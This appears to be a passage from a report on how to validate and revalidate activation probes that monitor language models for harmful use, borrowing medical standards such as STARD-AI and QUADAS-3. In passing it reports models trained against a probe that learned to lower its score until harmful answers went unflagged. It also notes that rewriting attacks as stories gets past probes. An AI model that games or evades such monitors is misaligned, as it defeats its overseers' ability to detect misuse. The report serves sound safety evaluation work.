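In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) compared how different types of update to two models affected probes for harm, high stakes, private data and refusal. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of tests, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for private data were the most fragile and probes for refusal the least.

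Shire and Kim found no such falls in AUROC at the layers they had selected, and they don't explain the difference. Duan's probes read only the last token, at six fixed layers, and were trained on fewer than 700 examples, while Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens, chose the best layer and used 3,200 examples. Duan's probes may therefore have had a weaker signal, which would make their AUROC more likely to fall.

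Duan also repaired probes without labels, by running the same prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This fixed all 111 cases that needed repair, but a case counted as fixed if the probe recovered half of its lost AUROC or its AUROC rose above 0.70. When Shire and Kim tried one version of the method, the false-positive rate remained off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test. A company that repairs a probe this way still has to check the threshold.

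*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) instead uses probes that take as input how similar a text's activations are to those of reference texts in the same model. These probes held up better than standard probes under quantisation and fine-tuning. The published comparison uses AUROC, so it doesn't show whether a threshold chosen before those changes would still work afterwards.

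New software may also invalidate a probe. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), the researchers reran saved probes for seven models in their current software environment. Five gave nearly the same results as before, but the probe for a Mistral model stopped 12% of 40 attacks instead of the 82% originally reported. A newly trained probe stopped 80%. It is unclear whether the software caused the fall.

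The other is using the probe's score to train the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models that learned to lower the score of a frozen probe. The average scores of harmful and harmless answers both fell, until the probe no longer flagged the harmful ones. The probe's earlier accuracy figures no longer applied to the trained model.

### Changes in the traffic

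Traffic can change while the model stays the same. A company may launch in a new country, accept longer inputs or let the model work as an agent, whose transcripts mix the user's requests with web pages, code and error messages. The validation study may have covered none of this. Llorente-Saguer, for example, used only single, cleanly formatted prompts in English. Several of Google's probes failed on very long prompts. When Tsatsos set thresholds to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

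A company can monitor the inputs without labels by tracking how much of its traffic falls into each language, length or product. It can also track the flag rate and the distribution of scores. Banks monitor credit scores with the population stability index, which compares the current share pₖ of each category with its earlier share qₖ:

PSI = Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ) × ln(pₖ / qₖ)

Drift monitoring is good at detecting changes in ordinary use but very poor at detecting changes in rare harm. If agent transcripts grow from 1% to 10% of traffic, the population stability index is 0.22, and many banks would investigate anything above 0.1. If a new kind of attack grows from 0.01% to 0.1% of traffic, the index would be only 0.002, even if the company could put those attacks in their own category.

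Monitoring the flag rate also raises alarms about changes that don't matter. With a million texts a day and a flag rate of 1%, chance alone moves the daily number of flags by only about 2%, so almost any real change will be statistically significant. Shire and Kim had a similar problem with a general test for differences between the old and new scores, which caught 97% of the damaging model updates but cleared only 54% of the harmless ones. An alarm should therefore lead someone to label a sample and use the labels to decide whether the probe needs work.

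Measures of this kind cannot show sensitivity. A falling flag rate may mean that harm has become rarer or that the probe has stopped detecting it. In 2006, a Swedish county noticed an unexpected fall of about a quarter in its recorded chlamydia cases. Two widely used tests were missing a new variant of the bacterium that lacked the stretch of DNA they targeted. The variant had spread partly because infected people tested negative and went untreated.

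Adjusting the threshold automatically to keep the flag rate constant has the same drawback as a fixed review workload. Shire and Kim simulated such an adjustment after a model update, while the harmful share of traffic rose from 1% to 5%. In most of their tests, sensitivity fell to between 21% and 23%. It could not have been much higher, because a detector that flags about 1.4% of traffic can catch at most 28% of the harmful prompts when 5% of traffic is harmful.

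### Attackers who adapt

The chlamydia variant arose by chance and spread by natural selection. But a person who wants to misuse a model can deliberately look for a gap in the detector, try again within seconds and tell others what worked. The comparison with medicine is weakest here, because a validation study relies on the cases not changing in response to the test.

A probe's overall sensitivity depends on the mix of attacks, which attackers choose. If they all switched to attacks rewritten as stories, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected would catch 57.5% of them. If they then reused only the stories the probe had missed, it would catch almost none, although its result on the test set would stay the same.

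A fixed test set cannot measure how well a probe withstands attackers who adapt, because its attacks don't respond to the probe's decisions. Even the set that Kramár and colleagues call "adaptive red teaming" contains attacks that a language model rewrote only once each. They also tried revising attacks repeatedly in response to feedback, but this did not work significantly better. They acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Old attacks are still worth keeping as a minimum test, because an attacker could evade a probe that misses them without devising a new attack.

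### What red-team results measure

Companies pay people to attack their systems, a practice called red-teaming, to learn about attackers who adapt. Cunningham and colleagues offered up to $35,000 for attacks that got past Anthropic's classifiers. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Each query from a participant counted as one attempt. The final column gives a 95% interval, calculated as if discoveries were independent random events.

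| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 (10–32) |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 9 (1–32) |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 9 (3–21) |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 (0.1–28) |

The cascade with a probe has the lowest rate, and no attack on it answered all eight questions at that level of detail. But the intervals overlap heavily. If the cascade were as easy to break as the oldest system, there would be about a 15% chance that it had at most one of the two systems' combined 14 vulnerabilities. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns.

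Sensitivity is the fraction of harmful cases that the detector catches, whereas the discovery rate is the number of successful attacks found per unit of effort. One successful attack can be reused for any number of harmful requests. The discovery rate is closer to the rating of a safe, which is the number of minutes the safe withstood a skilled person with specified tools.

Attackers' effort is hard to standardise. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from activity logs that participants spent 1,736 hours on the cascade with a probe. They made one discovery in that time, which is compatible with a true rate as high as one every 310 hours. The successful participant reported needing 30 hours, but a more skilled person might need fewer. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that got the cascade without a probe to answer all eight questions, but outside experts did, using considerable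 effort and automated tools. A system's result can therefore get worse because attackers improve, even if the system stays the same. The researchers conclude that regular red-teaming remains essential.

### Change control in medicine

Medical regulators have had to decide when a change to an approved device requires new evidence. The easiest case is a locked algorithm, which doesn't learn from use and always gives the same output for the same input. A company can lock a probe's weights and threshold, but the probe reads activations from a model that the company keeps changing. The lock should therefore also cover the model version, the software and the prompt format. When hospital laboratories replace the machine that runs a blood test, they measure the same samples on both machines. A company that changes its model can likewise score the same stored prompts with the old and new versions.

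The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts predetermined change control plans for planned changes. It issued final guidance on them in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains that a manufacturer can make changes the FDA authorised with the original application without submitting a new one.

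Planning revalidation in advance carries over well from diagnostic tests to activation probes. A company could commit to re-setting the threshold after every model update, name the prompts it will use and state the sensitivity below which it will retrain the probe. This would make it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result. Without a regulator, however, the company would approve its own plan. The plan would also cover only changes the company makes, not changes in how attackers behave.

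Post-market surveillance is meant to catch problems that nobody planned for. Manufacturers in the United States must report deaths and serious injuries to which their devices may have contributed. Misuse that a detector misses, unlike a missed cancer, seldom comes to light later. Users complain when the system blocks harmless requests, so ordinary feedback will reveal false alarms far more often than misses. Investigations of misuse, reports from outside researchers and a permanent bounty programme can uncover some of the misses.

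### A schedule for revalidation

The following schedule is for a hypothetical probe with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The company keeps 5,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts, labeled by experts and protected from tampering. It decided in advance that the probe must flag between 35 and 65 of the harmless prompts and at least 780 of the harmful ones.

| Trigger | Check | If the probe fails |
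|---|---|---|
| New software, hardware or quantisation | Score all stored prompts again | Find the cause before release |
| Fine-tuning or a new model version | Score all stored prompts again | Re-set the threshold, then retrain if sensitivity is still too low |
| A different model, or training that used the probe's score | Train a new probe and repeat the full validation | Don't deploy it |
| New language, product, input length or agent tool | Label a sample of the new traffic and test attacks of the new kind | Add examples, retrain and test on fresh cases |
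| Unusual flag rate or score distribution | Label random samples from each range of scores | Re-set the threshold or retrain, depending on the errors |
| Report of a successful attack | Test variations of it and search past traffic for similar cases | Retrain and commission new attacks |
| Three months without any other trigger | Label a random sample and run a new round of red-teaming | Treat any finding as a reported attack |

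Suppose the company fine-tunes its model, and the probe then flags 160 of the 5,000 harmless prompts and 870 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Resetting the threshold brings the false alarms back to 50, but the probe now catches only 760 harmful prompts, so it fails the test and needs retraining. A company that checked only the false-positive rate would have stopped after resetting the threshold and missed the four-point drop in sensitivity.

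The company may want to release the new model before the probe is retrained and tested. In the meantime, it can send more traffic, or all of it, to a classifier that reads the text rather than the model's activations. This costs more, and the classifier needs a threshold that the company has validated for use without the probe.

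## Reporting and appraisal standards from medicine, applied to probes

Readers can judge a probe's accuracy figures only if the paper explains how the researchers obtained them. Medical papers on diagnostic tests often left this out, so researchers and journal editors drew up two kinds of standard. A reporting guideline lists what a paper should include. An appraisal tool is a set of questions for judging whether the results are likely to be biased. A paper can follow a reporting guideline fully and still have badly biased results, for example if it reports that all its harmful prompts came from AdvBench and all its harmless ones from Alpaca.

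### STARD and its version for AI

The main reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy is STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy), which dates from 2003. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) describes the current version, a one-page list of 30 items that help readers judge the risk of bias and decide where the findings apply. To develop it, 85 people, including researchers, editors, journalists and funders, suggested changes and then indicated which ones they supported. A steering committee discussed the draft at a two-day meeting, and researchers, peer reviewers and editors tried it out.

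Several items added to STARD in 2015 address problems that are also common in probe research. Authors should state the planned sample size and how they chose it, and where readers can find the study's registration and protocol. They should also state a hypothesis, because without one it is easy to present almost any result as a success. Another new item covers the test's role relative to other tests. In STARD's terms, a probe used to select which exchanges a larger classifier reads is a triage test, while a probe whose score is averaged with the classifier's is an add-on.

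STARD-AI, which Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) published in September 2025, extends the list to tests based on AI. More than 240 people took part in a modified Delphi process, in which participants rate proposed items over several rounds. The guideline has 18 new or modified items, many of them about data and software. For example, authors should report where the data came from, who labelled them and whether they checked for errors that fall unevenly on different groups. The full list, *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, has 48 entries. These are the most important ones for probes:

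| Item | What a study of a probe should report |
|---|---|
| Intended use | What the probe should detect, on which model, and what happens after a flag |
| Eligibility and sampling | Source and dates of the exchanges, all exclusions, and whether the sample is random, consecutive or merely convenient |
| Annotators | Number and expertise of the labellers, what they read and how often they agreed; for a language model, its version, instructions and error rates |
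| Threshold rationale | The rule and data that set the threshold, and whether the researchers fixed it before the test |
| Blinding | Whether the labellers knew the probe's score |
| Indeterminate results | How many exchanges nobody could label or the probe failed to score, and how the analysis counted them |
| Severity distribution | How many harmful cases were blatant, subtle, minor or dangerous |
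| Representativeness | How the sample's prevalence and mix of prompts differ from those of real traffic |
| Flow diagram | The number of exchanges at each step from collection to analysis |
| Cross-tabulation | The two-by-two table for each kind of prompt and, for a cascade, the joint results of both detectors |
| Confidence intervals | Intervals that allow for clustering by user or template |
| Registration | A public, dated plan from before the test |

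Blinding matters mainly for the labellers, because a probe with fixed weights gives the same score whether or not anyone knows the correct label. Under the checklist, papers should also report the "alternative diagnoses" of people without the target condition, such as heartburn in patients with chest pain. These cases are the medical equivalent of hard negatives, so a paper on a cyber-misuse probe should report how many of the harmless prompts were security questions.

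Another guideline, TRIPOD+AI, covers models that combine several measurements into a prediction. It applies to probes because they combine thousands of activation values into one score. STARD-AI is better for studies of accuracy at a threshold, and TRIPOD+AI is better for studies that develop a probe or treat its scores as probabilities. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues) turns TRIPOD+AI into a scoring tool with 37 items and 136 elements. The matching appraisal tool, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Both sets cover the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis.

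### QUADAS-3 and the ideal trial

QUADAS is the appraisal tool for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Systematic reviewers are its main users, and they use it to decide how far to trust each study they include. Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues (2026) developed the current version, *QUADAS-3*, from recent evidence, comments from users of the previous version and pilot tests.

Reviewers first write down their question and describe an "ideal test accuracy trial" that would answer it. They then draw a flow diagram for each study and choose which of its accuracy estimates to assess. For each estimate, they judge the risk of bias in four domains: participants, index test, target condition and analysis. In the first three, they also judge applicability, meaning how well the study matches the question. Finally, they make an overall judgement. *Meta-Analytic Modeling to Define Decision Thresholds for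 Cerebrospinal Fluid Heparin-Binding Protein*, an early review using the tool, rated the overall risk high if any domain was high and low only if all four were low.

The previous version rated whole studies. Rating each estimate separately suits research on probes much better, because one paper may contain dozens of error rates of very different quality. For example, Kramár and colleagues report that their selected probe missed 3.0% of very long attacks, while a probe designed by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by automated trial and error, missed 4.8%. AlphaEvolve received feedback on some long prompts during its search, although the rest of the study kept such prompts for the final test. The researchers disclose this and doubt that it made much difference, but a reviewer should still rate the 4.8% as having a higher risk of bias than the 3.0%.

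For a probe on chat traffic, the question might be how accurately it identifies exchanges in which the chatbot gives useful help with a cyberattack. The ideal trial would then look like this:

| Domain | Ideal trial | Common departure |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | A random sample of all exchanges over four weeks, with no exclusions for length, language or topic | Attacks from one collection and harmless prompts from another |
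| Index test | Weights, threshold, model version and software fixed in advance; the probe scores every exchange without affecting it | A threshold chosen on the test data |
| Target condition | Two experts label each whole exchange independently, using a written definition and without seeing the score; a third settles disagreements | Labels based on a prompt's source |
| Analysis | A registered plan; every sampled exchange counts, including those the probe failed to score | Failures left out, or only the best of several results reported |

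The probe has to run in shadow mode, without blocking answers, because if an answer is cut off halfway, no one can find out whether the full answer would have been harmful. Other safeguards can stay on, but the study should describe them because they change which harmful exchanges occur.

At a prevalence of 0.1%, a sample of 200,000 exchanges would include about 200 harmful ones, enough to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within about 5.5 percentage points. If two experts each spent a minute on every exchange, the labelling would take nearly 6,700 hours. A company is unlikely to do this, but describing the ideal trial is still useful because it makes the compromises in a real study explicit. For example, a company that labels only a sample from each range of scores can see that its study departs from the ideal in the target condition and analysis domains. Even the ideal trial would cover only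 the attacks that users sent in those four weeks, so the company would still need red-teaming.

### Two company studies against the checklist

The studies of Google's and Anthropic's probes are among the most informative in the field. Neither claims to follow STARD-AI, and both were written for machine learning readers, so gaps are expected. The table checks the two papers against the twelve items.

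| Item | Kramár and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Reported: screening prompts to Gemini for cyberattacks, alone or before a language model | Reported: first stage of a cascade that guards Claude against CBRN requests |
| Eligibility and sampling | Partly: sources and filters, but no dates or sampling method | Partly: dates of the live test, but not the number of exchanges |
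| Annotators | Partly: "domain experts", with no number or rate of agreement | Partly: language models with a rubric, but no error rates; no labels for live flags |
| Threshold rationale | Reported: the rule, its weights and a later change to them | Partly: the rule for testing single classifiers, but not for the final cascade |
| Blinding | Absent | Absent |
| Indeterminate results | Absent | Absent |
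| Severity distribution | Partly: results by type of attack, but not by seriousness | Partly: how many dangerous questions an attack answered, and in how much detail |
| Representativeness | Partly: how the datasets differ from one another, but not from Gemini's overall traffic | Partly: live traffic for refusals, paid attackers for misses |
| Flow diagram | Absent | Absent |
| Cross-tabulation | Absent | Absent |
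| Confidence intervals | Partly: for the weighted error, and for probes reflecting only the choice of seed | Absent |
| Registration | Absent | Absent |

Kramár and colleagues deserve credit for publishing every detector's error rate on every test set, including the failures. They also report results under the weights they abandoned. To prevent leakage, they excluded the 1,711 of 2,147 very long attacks that shared a source with training prompts.

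The published numbers are inconsistent, so a flow diagram would have helped. The paper lists 918 short attacks, 320 conversations that turn malicious and 1,718 very long attacks in the test data. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reported miss rate on the malicious conversations is 13.51%, which matches 35 misses out of 259 but no whole number of misses out of 320. Nearly every detector's miss rates fit test sets of 431, 259 and 231 attacks, respectively. If those are the real sizes, the selected probe's 3.0% miss rate on very long attacks means seven misses out of 231, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 6%. With 1,718 attacks, the interval would be about 2% to 4%.

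The paper does not give the number of harmless security questions. The false-positive rates are consistent with a set of 149. If that is the number, the selected probe's 6.7% represents 10 false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 12%. It is also unclear whether the probe was trained on harmless security questions. One table marks them as training data, but the list of training examples contains only short attacks, unrelated harmless prompts and 41 malicious conversations. The small number of malicious conversations in training may help explain why the probe missed a quarter of those in the test.

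Two other gaps could bias the results in opposite directions. The researchers selected their probe after comparing test results, which could make its figures slightly too good. The effect is probably small, since three other probes had a lower test error. The attacks rewritten as stories may make the probes look worse than they are. An appendix defines a successful rewrite as one that gets past the monitor and draws a harmful answer, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the test set contains only successful rewrites. If it does, the published rates would overstate how often the probes miss story attacks in general.

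The same study shows why researchers need a rule for indeterminate results. When the researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve attack prompts, it found prompts so long that they crashed the servers. The scoring code had counted missing responses as successful attacks, and the researchers changed the code to count them as failures.

The main strength of the study by Cunningham and colleagues is that it tested the complete system on live traffic and against paid attackers. They also disclose that experts broke an earlier version, and they warn that their method of scoring recorded attacks may understate how many succeed. These recordings were cut to at most 20,000 tokens, so they do not test the very long inputs on which several of Google's probes failed.

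The number of exchanges in the live test isn't reported, but this probably matters little because a month of Claude's traffic is enough to measure a flag rate precisely. The lack of labels matters much more. Reviewers could have labeled 500 randomly chosen refusals in about a day, enough to estimate the system's precision to within five percentage points.

### How much guidelines improve reporting

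Medical papers have many of the same gaps, even after two decades of STARD. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations in which papers reported 1.4 more items on average after the 2003 version appeared (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.2). In *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines in Acute Point-of-Care Ultrasound Research*, 74 studies reported 66% of the items on average, and only five cited STARD in their methods.

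A journal can require authors to submit the STARD checklist, as *Radiology* has done since 2016. In *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use…*, Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023) compared 39 diagnostic studies that *Radiology* published in 2015 with 27 from 2019. The median number of items reported rose from 18 to 19.5 out of 29. The same group studied *European Radiology*, which only recommends STARD, in *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy studies published in European Radiology?* The table shows the share of papers that reported each of three items.

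| Item | *Radiology*, 2015 | *Radiology*, 2019 | *European Radiology*, 2015 | *European Radiology*, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow diagram | 38% | 96% | 21% | 50% |
| Cross-tabulation | 5% | 11% | 10% | 19% |
| Where to find the protocol | 59% | 67% | 10% | 29% |

Reporting improved in both journals, so some of the gain at *Radiology* would probably have happened without the requirement. The requirement seems to have had a large effect on flow diagrams, which editors can easily check, but no visible effect on the other two items. Even in 2019, only 11% of *Radiology* papers explained their sample size. Reporting in retrospective studies, which use existing data as most probe studies do, improved by only 1.4 items, and chance could explain that.

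Studies of medical AI are no better at meeting reporting standards. Thirteen studies in *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* met 54% of the TRIPOD+AI checklist on average. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* covers 91 studies, none of which fully met TRIPOD+AI or a similar checklist for medical imaging. In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity*, only 7 of 34 imaging studies reported how they handled missing data.

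The evidence from animal research is mixed. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested a way to improve compliance with ARRIVE, the reporting guideline for animal experiments, in a randomised trial. The *European Society of Sexual Medicine consensus statement* on animal models concludes from recent evidence that requiring an ARRIVE checklist at submission is not enough and that journals need stricter editorial policies. But *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* cites a study in which ten Nature journals improved more than comparable journals after they made a checklist compulsory.

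A guideline for probes would therefore probably improve reporting only slightly at first, mostly in items that are easy to add. Many probe studies appear on company websites or as preprints, with no editor to send an incomplete paper back. Conferences, governments that buy AI services and outside auditors could do part of that job.

### Secrecy, privacy and box-ticking

Companies are reasonably concerned that full reporting would help attackers. Publishing the threshold carries the least risk, because it is of little use to someone who cannot see the scores. Error rates by type of attack are more sensitive. Readers of Google's paper learn, for example, that rewriting an attack as a story works better than using a known jailbreak. Attackers can discover such weaknesses by trial and error, but publication saves them time.

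A company can publish the rule that set the threshold, the false-positive rate and the overall sensitivity, and give the detailed breakdown only to auditors. It can also delay publishing a weakness until it has fixed it, as is normal for software flaws. STARD-AI requires authors to state any restrictions on data and code, and whether the test's outputs are stored and auditable, but it doesn't require them to release everything. But other researchers cannot check or build on withheld results, so the company should state what it has withheld and who has seen it.

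Confidential traffic need not stop companies from following STARD, which has never required hospitals to publish patients' records. A flow diagram or a two-by-two table contains only counts, which reveal nothing about any one user. A company that regards its traffic volume as a trade secret can draw a random sample of a fixed size and publish its counts.

Auditors would still need to see some conversations to check the labels. Outsiders have had some access before. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American government AI security institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of their system. But trying to break a system requires much less access than checking its logs and labels. An auditor could work on the company's own computers, label a random sample of flagged and unflagged exchanges, and take away only the totals.

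Strong evidence shows that some researchers treat reporting checklists as a formality. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 250 animal studies from 2018. Eighteen claimed to comply with the ARRIVE reporting guidelines, and none came close to full compliance. Three included a completed checklist, but the entries didn't match the paper. The STARD-AI checklist accompanying a preprint on an acoustic test has nine blank entries, including sample size, registration, funding and data availability. Some of these items may not have applied, but the funding item applies to every study.

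Honest compliance with a reporting standard can also give readers false reassurance. *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* says it follows the core principles of STARD-AI, and mentions its "balanced disease groups" of 25 patients with each of two cancers. This design is disclosed, but one of the cancers is several times as common as the other, so the sample is unrepresentative and the study's predictive values would not hold in an ordinary clinic.

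The best safeguard against a carelessly completed checklist is to have someone who didn't write the paper fill it in, giving the page number and relevant passage for each item, and then to apply QUADAS-3 to the most important estimates. Flow diagrams and two-by-two tables are particularly useful because they are hard to fill in carelessly, since their totals have to agree with one another and with the published percentages. Checking these totals reveals the mismatch in Google's test sets.

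STARD-AI's length is a more practical problem. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists it as a limitation, along with the risk that AI will develop faster than the guideline. Researchers who find 48 entries too many could start with the twelve above.

### From accuracy to benefit

A paper could meet every standard and show that a probe is highly accurate, yet the probe might prevent no harm. In 1991, Dennis Fryback and John Thornbury described six levels of evidence for medical imaging. Good results at one level are usually necessary for success at the next, but they don't guarantee it. The levels translate to a harm detector as follows:

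| Level | Question in medicine | Question for a harm detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Is the image clear? | Does the probe return a stable score in time, for inputs of any length? |
| 2. Accuracy | Does the test separate the sick from the healthy? | Does it separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones? |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Does the result change the doctor's diagnosis? | Does the score change a reviewer's judgement? |
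| 4. Treatment | Does it change the treatment? | Does it change which answers the company blocks or which accounts it suspends? |
| 5. Patient outcome | Do patients live longer or better? | Do fewer people come to harm, and how much useful help do harmless users lose? |
| 6. Society | Is the benefit worth the cost? | Would the money prevent more harm elsewhere? |

Nearly all research on probes is at the first two levels. Anthropic's shadow deployment was a step towards level 4, but it changed nothing for users.

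A probe's accuracy can overstate its benefit because the model has other safeguards. Suppose that users send 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses 900 of them. A probe flags 800 of the 1,000, but the model would have refused 750 of those anyway. The probe's sensitivity is 80%, but it stops only 50 of the 100 harmful answers that would otherwise have reached a user. Bossuyt and colleagues likewise note that the accuracy a medical test adds to existing tests can be more informative than its accuracy alone.

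Blocking 50 answers may not prevent 50 harms either. Some of the users were only curious, and others will rephrase the request or switch to a model they can download and run without a probe. The benefit could also be larger than 50 prevented harms if attackers give up because they expect to be caught.

Level 3 takes the fewest resources to study. Reviewers read a set of conversations and decide what to do about each one, then see the probe's score and decide again. Medical researchers call this a diagnostic before-after study. *Quality assessment of diagnostic before-after studies* reports that no appraisal tool for such studies could be found, so an early version of QUADAS had to be adapted. For a probe, an independent panel should also judge whether the changed decisions were better, since a high score might lead reviewers to agree with a false alarm.

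Measuring outcomes requires comparing users with and without the detector. Comparing the months before and after its introduction would mix its effect with changes in traffic and attackers over the same period. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* describes randomised trials as the gold standard for showing that an intervention is safe and effective. A company could run one by randomly assigning accounts to its existing safeguards, either alone or with the probe added. It should put accounts that appear to belong to the same person in the same group, because an attacker refused on one account may try another.

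The company could not ethically leave a control group unprotected against requests for biological weapons. It could instead compare two systems that experts consider about equally safe, or vary only the response to a borderline flag, such as a refusal or a more cautious answer. For less dangerous misuse, such as spam or simple scams, a control group without the probe might be acceptable.

The main outcome could be the share of accounts that receive a harmful answer, as judged by reviewers who don't know which group an account belongs to. The trial should also measure the burden on harmless users, for instance through abandoned tasks, complaints and cancelled subscriptions, with separate figures for biologists and security researchers. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1 in 10,000 accounts to 1 in 20,000 at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 470,000 accounts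 in each group. Large services have enough users, but reviewers could not read every exchange, so they would have to sample by the same rule in both groups, using something other than the probe's score to find likely harm.

Harm outside the chat is much harder to measure. Victims' reports and police investigations could serve as outcomes for common crimes such as fraud, but few can be traced to a particular account. If one account in 10 million led to a serious attack and the probe halved that rate, the trial would need about 470 million accounts in each group. For the rarest and worst kinds of misuse, a company can measure how many harmful answers reach users but has to estimate how much harm each answer would have caused.
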